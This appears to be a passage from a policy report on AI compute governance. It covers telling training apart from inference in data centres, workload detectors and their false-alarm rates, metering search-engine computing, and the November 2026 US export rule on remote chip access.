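The registry would still help a regulator enforce a limit on each firm's computing. It would independently show how many chips the firm has and their rated speed, which are two of the four numbers needed to calculate how much computing the firm does.

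The registry would help less with rented chips, because it would list the cloud company that owns them and not the customers who use them. When a senator asked about such customers at the December hearing, Huang replied that they were not his customers and that knowing the end users was "a real problem".

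## Telling training and research apart from serving users

Some proposals would limit only computing that serves no outside user, and leave chatbots, search engines and other public services alone. That would suit a government that wants to slow the development of stronger models without taking existing ones away. But someone would have to sort each firm's computing by purpose, which neither a chip registry nor a location check can do.

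### What counts as non-user-facing

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking how much computing AI companies use for each stage of research and for outside customers. A lab's non-user-facing work includes:

- pretraining on a very large body of data;
- reinforcement learning on practice tasks;
- experiments, mostly smaller training runs that test designs and settings;
- synthetic data, which an existing model writes for a new one to learn from;
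- evaluations, in which a model takes tests of its abilities or safety;
- internal agents, which write code and run experiments for the lab's own staff.

Pretraining and most experiments are training in the strict sense, because they change a model's parameters. Generating synthetic data, testing models and running internal agents are inference, and reinforcement learning combines training and inference. A rule on work that doesn't serve users therefore has to distinguish training from inference, and also a lab's own inference from its customers'.

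A government might also want to exempt safety research. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that telling safety research from research that makes models more capable is harder than telling training from inference. Some safety research also makes models more capable.

### How labs divide their computing

The best public estimates come from company accounts. OpenAI's 2025 computing was split about evenly between research and inference. Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, and Epoch AI believes most of it went to research and training. Epoch AI also cites reported spending of $4.1 billion on training models, which would be about 60% of that bill if the two figures cover the same kinds of cost.

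The share may have risen since. Gan reports that, according to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. That figure can include serving people who use a free chatbot, so it is not quite the share spent on non-user-facing work.

Epoch AI points out that research may perform fewer operations than a final training run for the same money, because it uses chips less efficiently. A lab could therefore report a smaller share for research in FLOP than in dollars or chip-hours.

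Epoch AI found that only a small part of research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, goes into the final training runs of released models. It suggests that companies at the frontier have to pay for many experiments to learn which ideas work at scale, while followers can skip some of them.

Logs from a smaller project, the speech model Moshi, show the same pattern in more detail (*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, 2026). Designing the model and tuning its settings took 71% of the computing, debugging and failed runs took almost 14%, and training the final models took less than 4%. A rule that covered only final training runs would have missed more than 96% of the total, although one project can't represent a frontier lab.

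### The signs a cloud company already sees

Workload classification means using outward signs to judge what chips are doing, without reading the customer's code or data. Heim, Fist and colleagues made the early case for it in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They interviewed six cloud companies and found that many already collected useful signs to bill customers and keep machines running. The table shows the signs to expect in the two clearest cases.

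| Sign | Large training run | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Tens of thousands on one job | Many small groups, each running a copy of the model |
| Duration | Weeks or months, then it ends | Indefinite |
| Activity over a day | Nearly constant | Rises and falls with users' waking hours |
| Traffic between chips | Heavy, in regular patterns across the cluster | Mostly within each small group |
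| Traffic with the internet | Little | A steady flow of requests and answers |

Billing records are the hardest of these signs to fake, because a customer can't use 30,000 chips for three months without the cloud company knowing. They also give an upper limit on the size of a customer's training runs. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s at 40% of their rated speed for 16-bit numbers, so a customer with 5,000 H100s can't have done it in that time.

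Heim and colleagues suggest that customers declare what they plan to do, and that the cloud company check the declarations automatically and investigate doubtful cases. This works best if the cloud company has no stake in the result, but Google owns both data centres and an AI lab. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider with such close ties to a developer has an unusually strong incentive to report falsely. They suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for these firms.

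*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers, so low numerical precision isn't a reliable sign that a chip is being used for inference rather than training. A more basic difference is that training keeps changing the parameters in a chip's memory, while inference leaves them unchanged. A way to monitor those changes could be ready within three years, according to the same report.

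### What tests have shown since 2024

Heim and colleagues cited 95% accuracy for software that classifies AI workloads. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeats the figure as the accuracy of "identifying AI training", but the underlying data can't support that description.

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) labelled 3,430 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT and challenged researchers to work out, from a minute of chip readings, which of 26 kinds of neural network each job was training. Every labelled job was a training job, so a program could score 100% and still be unable to tell training from inference.

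Four studies from 2026 did test that distinction:

- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, then trained a program to recognise training.
- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cables, so that they did not have to trust the owner's software. Training stood out mainly because the chip draws less power for a moment each time it updates the model's parameters.
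- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter for a whole site. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging updates, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Their method follows this rhythm even when it drifts.
- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's but never showed the software any training. It learned what the permitted work looked like and flagged anything else.

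| Study | Tested on | Result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 9 types of Nvidia chip, at most 8 chips at once | Found 98.9% of training runs | 3.1% of other runs |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200, 17 language models | Sorted 97% of recordings correctly into training, inference and non-AI work | Included in the 97% |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulation only | Found at least 96% of undisguised training runs | 1% of five-minute periods |
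| Kimpson | One H200, one very small model | Flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods with training | One alarm in 8.8 hours |

These are good results for such simple measurements, and much better evidence than the MIT figure. But none of these studies compared a real training run on thousands of chips to a real service with millions of users.

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when a check covers thousands of jobs or chips. Suppose customers of a cloud company declare 10,000 jobs as inference, but 100 of them are really training. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, a check would catch 99 of the 100 but also flag about 300 honest jobs, so three out of four flags would be wrong. One alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 alarms an hour in a data centre with 100,000 chips. An inspector could ignore most of them by looking for many chips that raise alarms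 together, as they would in a large training run.

Customers may also disguise their work. In most of the 2026 tests, detection rates fell against at least some disguises, but the disguises also made training less efficient. Those that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69%. The most effective disguise in the simulated data centre almost doubled the computing needed to train a model to the same standard, and the meter still detected 87% of such runs within a day. A lab that hides its training this way partly slows its own progress, which may be what the regulator wanted.

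Kimpson's method has a different weakness. The inspector first has to record the permitted work on the owner's chips. If the owner secretly trains a model during the recording, the software may learn to treat training as normal and then miss later training without any sign that it has failed.

### Metering, attestation and proof of training

Engineers could also build the checks into the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes twenty mechanisms for monitoring chips, verifying firms' claims about them, or enforcing rules. It rates each as currently deployable, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative.

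Cloud companies' billing records are in the deployable group, and so is workload classification if customers cooperate. Classification that works even on disguised workloads is rated near-term, partly because nobody had tested it systematically when the paper came out in April 2026. Studies published since have begun to fill that gap. The three mechanisms that would reveal most about a chip's work generally need more research.

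An on-chip meter would count the operations that a chip performs. The cheapest option would be to adapt the counters already in the H100. However, Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's firmware may be able to tamper with them. Two designs that are harder to tamper with would spread thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, or seal the chip in an enclosure with a guard processor. The paper cites an estimate that the hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chip companies had started in April 2026, the meters would become common sometime between late 2031 and 2034.

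Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about the software it has run. A protected area of the chip holds the signing key, so a regulator can trust the statement without seeing the model or the data. The H100 has such an area, but as of April its protections did not cover jobs that run on several GPUs, and frontier training needs thousands. The paper rates simpler attestation built on these commercial features as near-term, but says that versions able to resist a government with physical access to the chips need research.

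Proof of training requires the developer to save copies of the model's parameters at intervals and record the data used between them. An inspector picks a few intervals, repeats the training and checks that the results match. This could confirm how a company trained a declared model, but it can't rule out a second, undeclared one unless a meter also shows that the declared work accounts for all the chips' operations.

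Even if all three worked perfectly, they would mainly help separate training from inference. A meter counts the same number of operations whether a customer or a researcher submitted the query, and an attestation would name the same model in either case.

### Where the boundary blurs

Reinforcement learning is the first difficulty, because a model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. Learning from it takes about six, because the chips process the token again and then work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter. If the model learns from each attempt once, generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations.

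But generation takes up far more of the chips' time. If chips reach 10% of their rated speed when generating text and 40% when learning, generation takes 57% of the chip-hours. If the lab learns from only one attempt in four, that share rises to 84%. The real figures vary between labs, but a training method can consist mostly of inference. A lab can also run the two parts on separate chips, and the chips that generate attempts then look much like chips that serve customers. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings don't show whether a probe could tell them apart, because the training they recorded was fine-tuning.

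Labs can also move chips between uses. According to Gan, Anthropic describes its computing power in a filing as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Customers use less computing power at night, so a lab has reason to give the spare chips to researchers until morning. The site then stays busy around the clock, which hides one of the signs in the table above. This flexibility has limits. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that if its needs change, some of the infrastructure it has leased may suit them poorly.

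The hardest requests to classify come from the lab's own staff. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that is 240 million tokens a day, about the same as 18,000 customers each asking for ten 1,000-word answers. A thousand such researchers would use as many tokens as 18 million such customers.

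Researchers' agents may run on the same chips as customers' agents and do the same kind of work, such as finding a bug in a program. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* argues that if a lab shifts computing power towards internal inference, this could be a sign that AI is doing more of its research. A regulator who exempted all inference would therefore miss some of the work it most wanted to see.

### One day on a shared cluster

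Suppose a lab has 10,000 identical chips. It uses them to serve customers and its own staff and agents, and to run reinforcement learning on its next model. Most of the chips serve customers during the 12 busiest hours, and the lab moves many of them to research at night.

| Use | Chips by day | Chips by night | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | 6,000 | 2,500 | 102,000 | 42.5% |
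| Answering staff and internal agents | 1,500 | 2,500 | 48,000 | 20% |
| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | 1,000 | 3,000 | 48,000 | 20% |
| Updating the new model's parameters | 1,500 | 2,000 | 42,000 | 17.5% |

A perfect detector of training would detect only the last row, which is 17.5% of the computing. An auditor who treated reinforcement learning as a single job would put training's share at 37.5%. If the rule covers all computing that serves no outside user, the correct share is 57.5%.

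Whether the lab is breaking the law depends on which computing the regulator counts as serving users. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested a 70% minimum for outside users. The lab would easily meet it if the regulator counted all inference, which makes up 82.5% of its computing, but only 42.5% serves customers. The measured share would also depend on the time of the check, since customers get 60% of the chips by day and 25% at night.

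A request to speed up a piece of code counts as serving users if it comes from a software company with a paid account, but not if it comes from an agent working for the lab's research team. The chip performs the same operations and draws the same power in both cases, so the only evidence of the difference is the account name in the lab's records. If the research team used ordinary customer accounts, the lab's user-serving share would appear to rise from 42.5% to 62.5%.

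An auditor could compare those records with bills and payments. If the lab says it used 150,000 chip-hours to serve customers but its paying customers account for only 100,000, it has to explain the rest. This works less well for free services, which leave no payments to check, and a lab can bill itself through a subsidiary. Still, the records should exist. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* says that frontier companies probably track their computing closely to control costs, and that the main difficulty is sorting it into categories.

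### The cases that remain easy

Very large pretraining runs are the easiest to recognise. A run the size of Grok 4's would occupy 100,000 H100s for about 21 weeks at 40% of their rated speed for 16-bit numbers. The chips work on one job, exchange updates with each other in a regular pattern and exchange little data with the internet. A developer might disguise one of these signs, but hiding all of them would be difficult and would waste a lot of expensive computing.

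Dividing a training run among several cloud companies would do little to help a developer stay below a regulatory threshold. Heim and colleagues argue that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computing power as the last. If a government set its threshold just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each part of the next run below it, and few companies can supply that much.

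Training over ordinary internet connections is a bigger threat in the long run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way, on machines spread across continents. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the most advanced ones.

Some user-serving work is easy to classify as well. A company that rents chips to run someone else's finished model, and has no researchers of its own, has little training or research to hide. Its computing use rises and falls with its customers' requests, and its bills should roughly match its chip-hours.

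Most of a frontier lab's experiments, its reinforcement learning and its internal agents fall between these extremes. A regulator could use outside measurements to check that no large undeclared pretraining run is under way, but would have to rely on the lab's own records for most of the rest.

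## What a limit on search queries would have to measure

Google's search engine is probably the most widely used service that runs on AI chips. A government might want to limit the computing behind it, for example to save electricity, or to exempt that computing from a limit on AI research. Either way, someone would have to measure that computing, which is harder for a search engine than for a training run.

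### How a search engine answers a query

When someone searches for "can I freeze cooked rice", the engine interprets the words, finds pages that might help, ranks them, picks advertisements and often writes a summary. Machine-learning models now do part of each step.

| Step | What the engine does | Learned models | Main hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the words | Corrects spelling and works out what the person wants | RankBrain since 2015, BERT since 2019 | Accelerators |
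| Retrieving pages | Looks up candidate pages in an index of the web | Matching by meaning since 2018 | Mostly ordinary processors |
| Ranking | Orders the candidates by many signals | RankBrain, BERT and later models | Both |
| Choosing advertisements | Runs an auction that considers each bid and the chance of a click | Click prediction since before 2015 | Both |
| Writing a summary | Reads text from the pages and writes an answer | AI Overviews since 2024, AI Mode since 2025 | Accelerators |

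RankBrain turns words into lists of numbers so that the search engine can match a new query to similar earlier ones. Google said in 2016 that the system ran on its TPUs. BERT is a small language model that processes the words of a query in relation to each other, which helps it interpret words such as "to" and "from" that older systems often ignored. By late 2020, Google was using it on almost every search in English. AI inference was therefore part of search well before ChatGPT came out in 2022, even for people who saw only a list of links.

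AI Overviews are the summaries that appear above the links. AI Mode replaces the list of links with a conversation and can split one question into several searches that run at the same time. The models that write these answers are much larger than BERT, so they need far more computing power.

### Searches, tokens and energy

Google said in March 2025 that people make more than 5 trillion searches a year. Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* reports that Google had earlier given a figure of 1.2 trillion a year from 2012 to 2015, then said only "trillions" for almost nine years. A Google executive still put the number at about five trillion in March 2026, according to the Daily Tribune (2026). It is probably higher now, since Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported in October that searches had grown at their fastest yearly rate in five years,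 according to Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

Pichai (2026) said in *I/O 2026* that Google's models processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products in May 2026, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that. The latest total comes to about 1.2 billion tokens a second, but Pichai did not say how many were for Search. Outside developers who pay for Google's models accounted for about 320 million a second, and Google's own developer tools for about 35 million. If the total includes both, at most 870 million a second remain for Search, the Gemini chatbot and everything else. That would be about 5,500 tokens per search if Search used them all.

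The best official figure for energy per request covers the Gemini app, not Search. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, 33 times less than a year before. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses the usual figure for a web search, 0.3 watt-hours, which comes from a 2009 Google blog post. That post predates RankBrain, BERT and AI summaries, so the figure is a poor guide to the energy a search uses today.

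If each of five trillion searches a year used as much energy as a median Gemini prompt, 0.24 watt-hours, Search would use 1.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Citing Google's environmental report, the energy writer Joshi (2026) reports in *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* that the company's total electricity use rose from 31 TWh in 2024 to 43 TWh in 2025. Search would therefore account for only about 3% of the 2025 total.

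### An illustration: how many chips the summaries need

The following estimate uses assumed values for the model and the length of its answers, because Google does not publish them. Five trillion searches a year is about 159,000 a second. Suppose a fifth of them get a summary from a model with 20 billion active parameters, meaning those it uses for each token. The model reads 4,000 tokens of web pages and writes 300. At two FLOP per parameter per token:

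- One summary takes 2 × 20 billion × 4,300 = 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP.
- About 32,000 summaries a second take 5 × 10^18 FLOP per second.
- A chip that achieves 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, roughly 30% of an H100's rated 16-bit speed, can write almost two summaries a second, so the service needs about 18,000 chips.

Each of these assumptions could be wrong. Probably more than a fifth of searches got a summary even in 2025. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues sent 5,000 real users' queries to Google in December 2025 and got an AI Overview for 51.5% of them. That may overstate the share for all searches, because the sample may have underrepresented the most popular queries, and only 8.1% of the trending queries they tried got a summary.

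The model may also process more input. OpenAI's web search tool adds about 8,000 tokens to the model's input per call, according to *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026). The table shows how the estimate changes with these assumptions. The first row assumes that there are no summaries and that a model of BERT's original size (110 million parameters) processes 20,000 tokens of candidate passages per search.

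| Case | Requests per second | FLOP per request | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking only, no summaries | 159,000 | 4.4 × 10^12 | 2,300 |
| A fifth of searches get a summary | 32,000 | 1.7 × 10^14 | 18,000 |
| 51.5% of searches get a summary | 82,000 | 1.7 × 10^14 | 47,000 |
| 51.5%, and the model reads 8,000 tokens | 82,000 | 3.3 × 10^14 | 90,000 |
| Every search, with a model ten times larger | 159,000 | 1.7 × 10^15 | 900,000 |

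The number of searches is the same in all five rows, but the number of chips varies by a factor of almost 400.

These figures are averages, but a search company needs enough chips for its busiest hour. Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that use of Search reached an all-time high during the World Cup. If peak use were twice the average, each estimate of the chips needed would double.

Google's published figures allow a partial check of the 18,000-chip case. That many H100s would draw about 23 megawatts before cooling, or 0.2 watt-hours per summary, close to the 0.24 watt-hours Google measured for a Gemini prompt. The summaries would account for 11% of Google's tokens.

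The cases in the last two rows of the table both use about 680 million tokens a second, but one needs ten times as many chips as the other. Both would fit within the 870 million tokens a second that remain in Google's total for Search and its other products. A regulator who knew exactly how many searches Google answered and how many tokens it processed for them still could not tell which case was closer to the truth.

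The estimate also shows how small search could be compared with other uses of AI chips. Eighteen thousand H100s are about 0.04% of the world's AI computing power, and even 900,000 are about 2%. Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.5 million, a gap larger than any of the cases in the table.

### The computing behind one query

A rule that counted searches would treat a request for a shop's website the same as a question that needs several pages of explanation. Grossman and colleagues got summaries for 95% of complex questions from Reddit but only 17% of short product searches. Even searches that produce an answer can require very different amounts of work. Queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones, and according to *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, longer reasoning can use much more energy per query.

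The largest differences come from agents. In May, Google announced "information agents" in Search, which search in the background around the clock for what a user has asked for. If an agent checked the web once an hour for 30 days and wrote a summary each time, one request would need 720 times as much computing as an ordinary summary.

Costs also fall. Google cut the cost of its core AI responses in Search by more than 30% after moving them to its Gemini 3 models, according to Search Engine Journal. A fixed conversion rate from searches to FLOP would soon be wrong, and a company could stay below a cap on searches while doing far more computing for each one. These problems are reason enough to reject a cap on searches, but a cap on computing would avoid them.

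One search's share of that computing is hard to measure because a chip works on many users' requests together, so the energy used by a query depends on how many other people are using the chip at that moment. Suppose a chip and its server draw 1,250 watts while generating answers for 50 people, or 25 watts per person. If half of them leave and the power draw stays nearly the same, each remaining person's share almost doubles, although the answers have not changed.

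Elsworth and colleagues dealt with this by measuring whole machines. They identified every model that serves the Gemini app, including the small ones that sort and route prompts, and found which machines ran them. Then they divided the total energy those machines used by the number of prompts. This gives an average per prompt rather than a measurement of each one. An average is usually enough for a regulator, so shared chips are a serious obstacle only to charging for or licensing individual queries. FLOP are even easier than energy to assign to a query, because the company can calculate them from the model's size and the number of tokens.

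A search engine can also cache an answer, which means saving it for the next person who asks the same thing. A cached answer takes almost no accelerator time. Google has said that 15% of each day's searches are new, so at least 24,000 a second can't come from a saved answer to the same query. The other 85% have come up before, but the old answer may be out of date, or the right answer may depend on where the person is.

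A cache's hit rate doesn't show how much computing the cache saved. In the small search assistant described in *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search*, 89.3% of database lookups succeeded. But a single query can involve many lookups. If nine out of ten succeed, the hit rate is 90%, yet the language model may still have to write a new answer to every query. The paper therefore doesn't use its hit rate to estimate how much inference was avoided. Caching makes a count of searches a poor basis for estimating computing, but a regulator can avoid this problem by measuring at the accelerators, since a query answered with a saved response never reaches them.

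### Permission and privacy

No regulator could approve searches one at a time. If an official spent one second on each, 159,000 officials would have to be on duty at any moment. An automatic check would be faster, but it would still delay a service whose users expect results in well under a second. Google cut Search's response time by more than 35% in five years. AI summaries can take longer, because they appear a few words at a time while the user reads, but the first results still have to arrive quickly.

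The need for fast answers rules out approval in advance, but a company could comply with a quota without this delay. The regulator would grant it a daily allowance of computing, and a counter in the data centre would subtract what each machine used, like a prepaid electricity meter. Reporting the total afterwards would not slow answers down either.

Privacy is a bigger concern if officials want to see what people searched for. Search logs can reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a plan to leave a job, and removing names does not reliably hide who made the searches. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Within days, reporters at *The New York Times* identified one user from her searches.

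A regulator does not need to read any queries to know how many chip-hours Search used. It would need some access to them to check whether the company had labelled its work honestly, but an auditor could examine a small sample inside the company and take away only the results. EU law already requires Google to share anonymised query data with rival search engines, so regulators do not treat these logs as completely off limits. But a government that collected every query to enforce a computing limit would be running a surveillance system, and what it learned about computing would not justify that.

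### Search, assistants and agents

The hardest problem is deciding what counts as a search. This was fairly clear in 2015, when someone typed a few words and got a page of links. Google has since combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one service, and *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) describes the two and traditional search as becoming a single product. Pichai said in May that Search had become less about individual queries and felt more like "an ongoing conversation".

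A regulator would have to decide whether each message in that conversation is a new search. It would also have to decide how to treat image searches. People use Google Lens for these more than 25 billion times a month, equal to about 6% of the 5 trillion searches a year. People can also now ask an AI model questions inside Google Maps and YouTube, which are not search engines in the usual sense but often answer the same questions.

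People can also use the search box to start work that wouldn't have counted as search a few years ago. Fortune reported in May that users can ask an agent there for a custom report on topics from apartment hunting to financial news. Google also announced that Search would write code to build interactive displays for individual questions, as well as small applications that users could return to.

If a law limited AI agents but exempted search, a company could put its agents behind the search box. It could likewise avoid a limit on search that exempted assistants by sending difficult questions to its chatbot.

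Even with better meters, a law would still need a definition of "search". A regulator could instead use a technical test, such as a maximum of 10^15 FLOP per request. That would clearly separate the summaries in the illustration, at about 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP, from an agent that runs for a month. But a company could divide a long task into many small requests, and the limit would go out of date like other fixed thresholds. The test might therefore work as a rough filter, but not as a lasting definition of search.

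### What a cap would do to users

If a government capped a company's searches at this year's total and demand grew by 10% next year, the company would use up its allowance in late November. It could either turn people away for the rest of the year or ration searches from January. Both would be very unpopular, and a search engine that stopped working would do more harm than most of the risks the cap might address.

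Under a cap on computing, the company could still give everyone links but write fewer summaries. It could also switch to a smaller model. Going from 200 billion active parameters to 20 billion would cut the computing for each summary by 90%. Some answers would be worse, but nobody would lose access to search. The objection that a cap would turn users away is therefore much stronger against a limit on queries than against a limit on computing.

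But limiting search could speed up development of stronger models, because a company could move the spare chips to research. If the company in the illustration had to halve its summaries, it would free about 9,000 chips, enough to reach the EU's training threshold in about a month. A limit on computing for search therefore makes sense mainly as a way to save electricity, unless a separate limit covers research.

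### What a search company could report

Reporting a total is far easier than metering or licensing queries. The table lists the possible rules, from the least practical to the one that large companies can already follow.

| Rule | Is it practical? | What the regulator would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for every query | No | What people search for, at a high cost to privacy |
| A meter reading for every query | Only as an estimated share of a busy machine | Little more than an average would show |
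| Average energy per request | Yes, for a defined product | How efficient the service is |
| Total chip-hours and energy for Search | Yes, if the company labels its work consistently | The size of the service |
| Total electricity for the company | Yes, Google already publishes it | An upper limit on all its computing |

Google's study of the Gemini app shows how the fourth rule could work. The company would list the models behind Search, including those that rank pages and choose advertisements, and find the machines that run them. For each machine it would then calculate:

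energy = power × hours assigned to Search × PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the energy used by the whole data centre divided by the energy used by its computers. Multiplying a machine's energy use by PUE adds its share of cooling and other overhead. Google's average PUE is about 1.09, according to Clubic's *+37%, malgré ses efforts, la consommation de électrique de Google explose* (2026), so a machine that draws 10 kilowatts for 24 hours would count as about 262 kilowatt-hours. Adding this up over all the machines would give Search's energy use, and adding up the hours of each type of chip would give its computing capacity.

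The law would have to state what to include when measuring a query's energy use. Elsworth and colleagues counted the energy used by cooling, the servers around the accelerators, and machines kept idle in case demand rises. A narrower method used in earlier studies would have given 0.10 watt-hours for the same prompt, less than half their figure. The figure for water is disputed for a similar reason. Google counted only the water that cools its data centres, about five drops per prompt. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, reports researchers' objection that the real figure is far higher once it includes water used by power plants.

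A regulator should also ask for a total or a mean, not a median like the one Google published. If 99 requests use 0.24 watt-hours each and one long agent task uses 100 watt-hours, the median is 0.24 but the mean is 1.24. The agent task uses about four-fifths of the energy but doesn't affect the median.

Voluntary reporting is not reliable enough for regulation. Joshi notes that Amazon stopped publishing its electricity figures a few years ago. A legal duty to report would prevent that and let the regulator set one method for every company.

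Google's total electricity use alone would reveal only very large changes in search. The 900,000 chips in the illustration's largest case would use about 10 TWh a year before cooling, almost a quarter of Google's electricity in 2025. The 18,000 chips would use only 0.2 TWh, which would be easy to miss in a year when the company's total rose by 12 TWh. The regulator would need separate figures for Search to detect a service of that size.

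Those separate figures depend on the company's own labels. An auditor could check randomly chosen machines for research labelled as Search, and compare the reported energy with the number of answers. If the energy doubled while the number and length of answers stayed about the same, the company would have to explain why. If it had switched to a larger model, for example, it could let the auditor confirm the model's size without publishing it.

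## The 2026 US rule on remote access and its exemption for recommender systems

For years, American export controls restricted who could receive an AI chip but not who could use it. A Chinese company barred from buying an H100 could rent one in Malaysia, connect to it from Beijing and train a model. In November 2026 the United States restricted this practice by making a chip's export depend on who will later use it. The new rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", so a data centre that relies on the exemption has to distinguish running recommender systems for users from everything else the same chips could do.

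### Why renting was legal

According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules. The agency reaffirmed this in 2014. It also took the view that letting foreign customers use software on an American server was not an export, as long as they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

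This made sense if the danger was a foreign company obtaining the machine or the code, but a lab that wants to train a model mainly needs the chip's output.

Since November 2023, a company with its headquarters in China has needed a licence to obtain advanced chips anywhere in the world, so it cannot buy them without one even for its own data centre in Singapore. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* reports that the agency confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they might have received without a proper licence, and a Chinese company could still rent chips from a foreign owner.

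In August, US officials were reviewing how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the review to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

### Customer screening in January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the first conditions on remote users, as part of the January policy on selling H200s to China. An exporter must find out how the Chinese buyer screens its customers and send the agency a description. If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must also list the intended remote users from China, Macau, Russia, Iran and four other countries, including foreign subsidiaries of companies based in those countries.

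The exporter must confirm that no military or military-intelligence user will get remote access to the chips. The cloud company may not transfer the parameters of a model trained on the chips to an end user not listed in the application, unless the agency authorises it. It also may not give a military user remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

These conditions come close to regulating use, but they are hard to enforce. The American exporter must rely largely on what a buyer in China tells it, and a model's parameters can be copied without anything going missing. The conditions also apply only to sales under this policy, and there may be few new ones. Nvidia said in November that it was "no longer shipping" the H200 and some other chips, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

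### How the November rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to export an advanced AI chip, or to transfer it within a foreign country, if the supplier knows that the chip will go into a data centre that gives significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Officials decide on applications case by case.

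The agency regulates the movement of the chip, as before, and makes the licence depend on the data centre's customers, so it did not have to redefine renting as an export. Lawyers call this kind of licence condition an end-use control, and the United States has long used such controls for goods that could help build missiles or chemical weapons.

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoids finding out. A chip seller therefore can't protect itself by never asking who its customers are. Under the rule, exporters, foundries and data centres should check who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

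The rule classifies a customer by where it, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese, even if all its staff and users are there. A Singaporean company that runs a freely downloadable Chinese model for its own customers probably does not, as long as it isn't doing so on the developer's behalf.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed multiplied by the bit length of its numbers. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that the total can be at one data centre or across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance work between them and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's chips over connected buildings. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating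 the computing for Chinese customers from the rest.

The rule also covers changes made after the chips are sold. Suppose a data centre in Japan buys 5,000 chips for Japanese customers and a year later wants to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese lab. It would then need a licence, even though the original sale was lawful. This requirement applies to whoever holds the chips at the time, even if they had no part in the original sale. US rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, but this one does not.

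Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, if they want to keep serving them. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a cloud company that needs new Nvidia chips every year, but weaker for an owner that plans to rent out its existing chips until they wear out. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the agency's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments are contestable, so the first enforcement cases could end up in court.

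The agency is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the terms. It has threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

### How much computing the threshold allows

An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit of 12 million. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so around 330 reach it. Either number would fit in a few rows of data centre cabinets.

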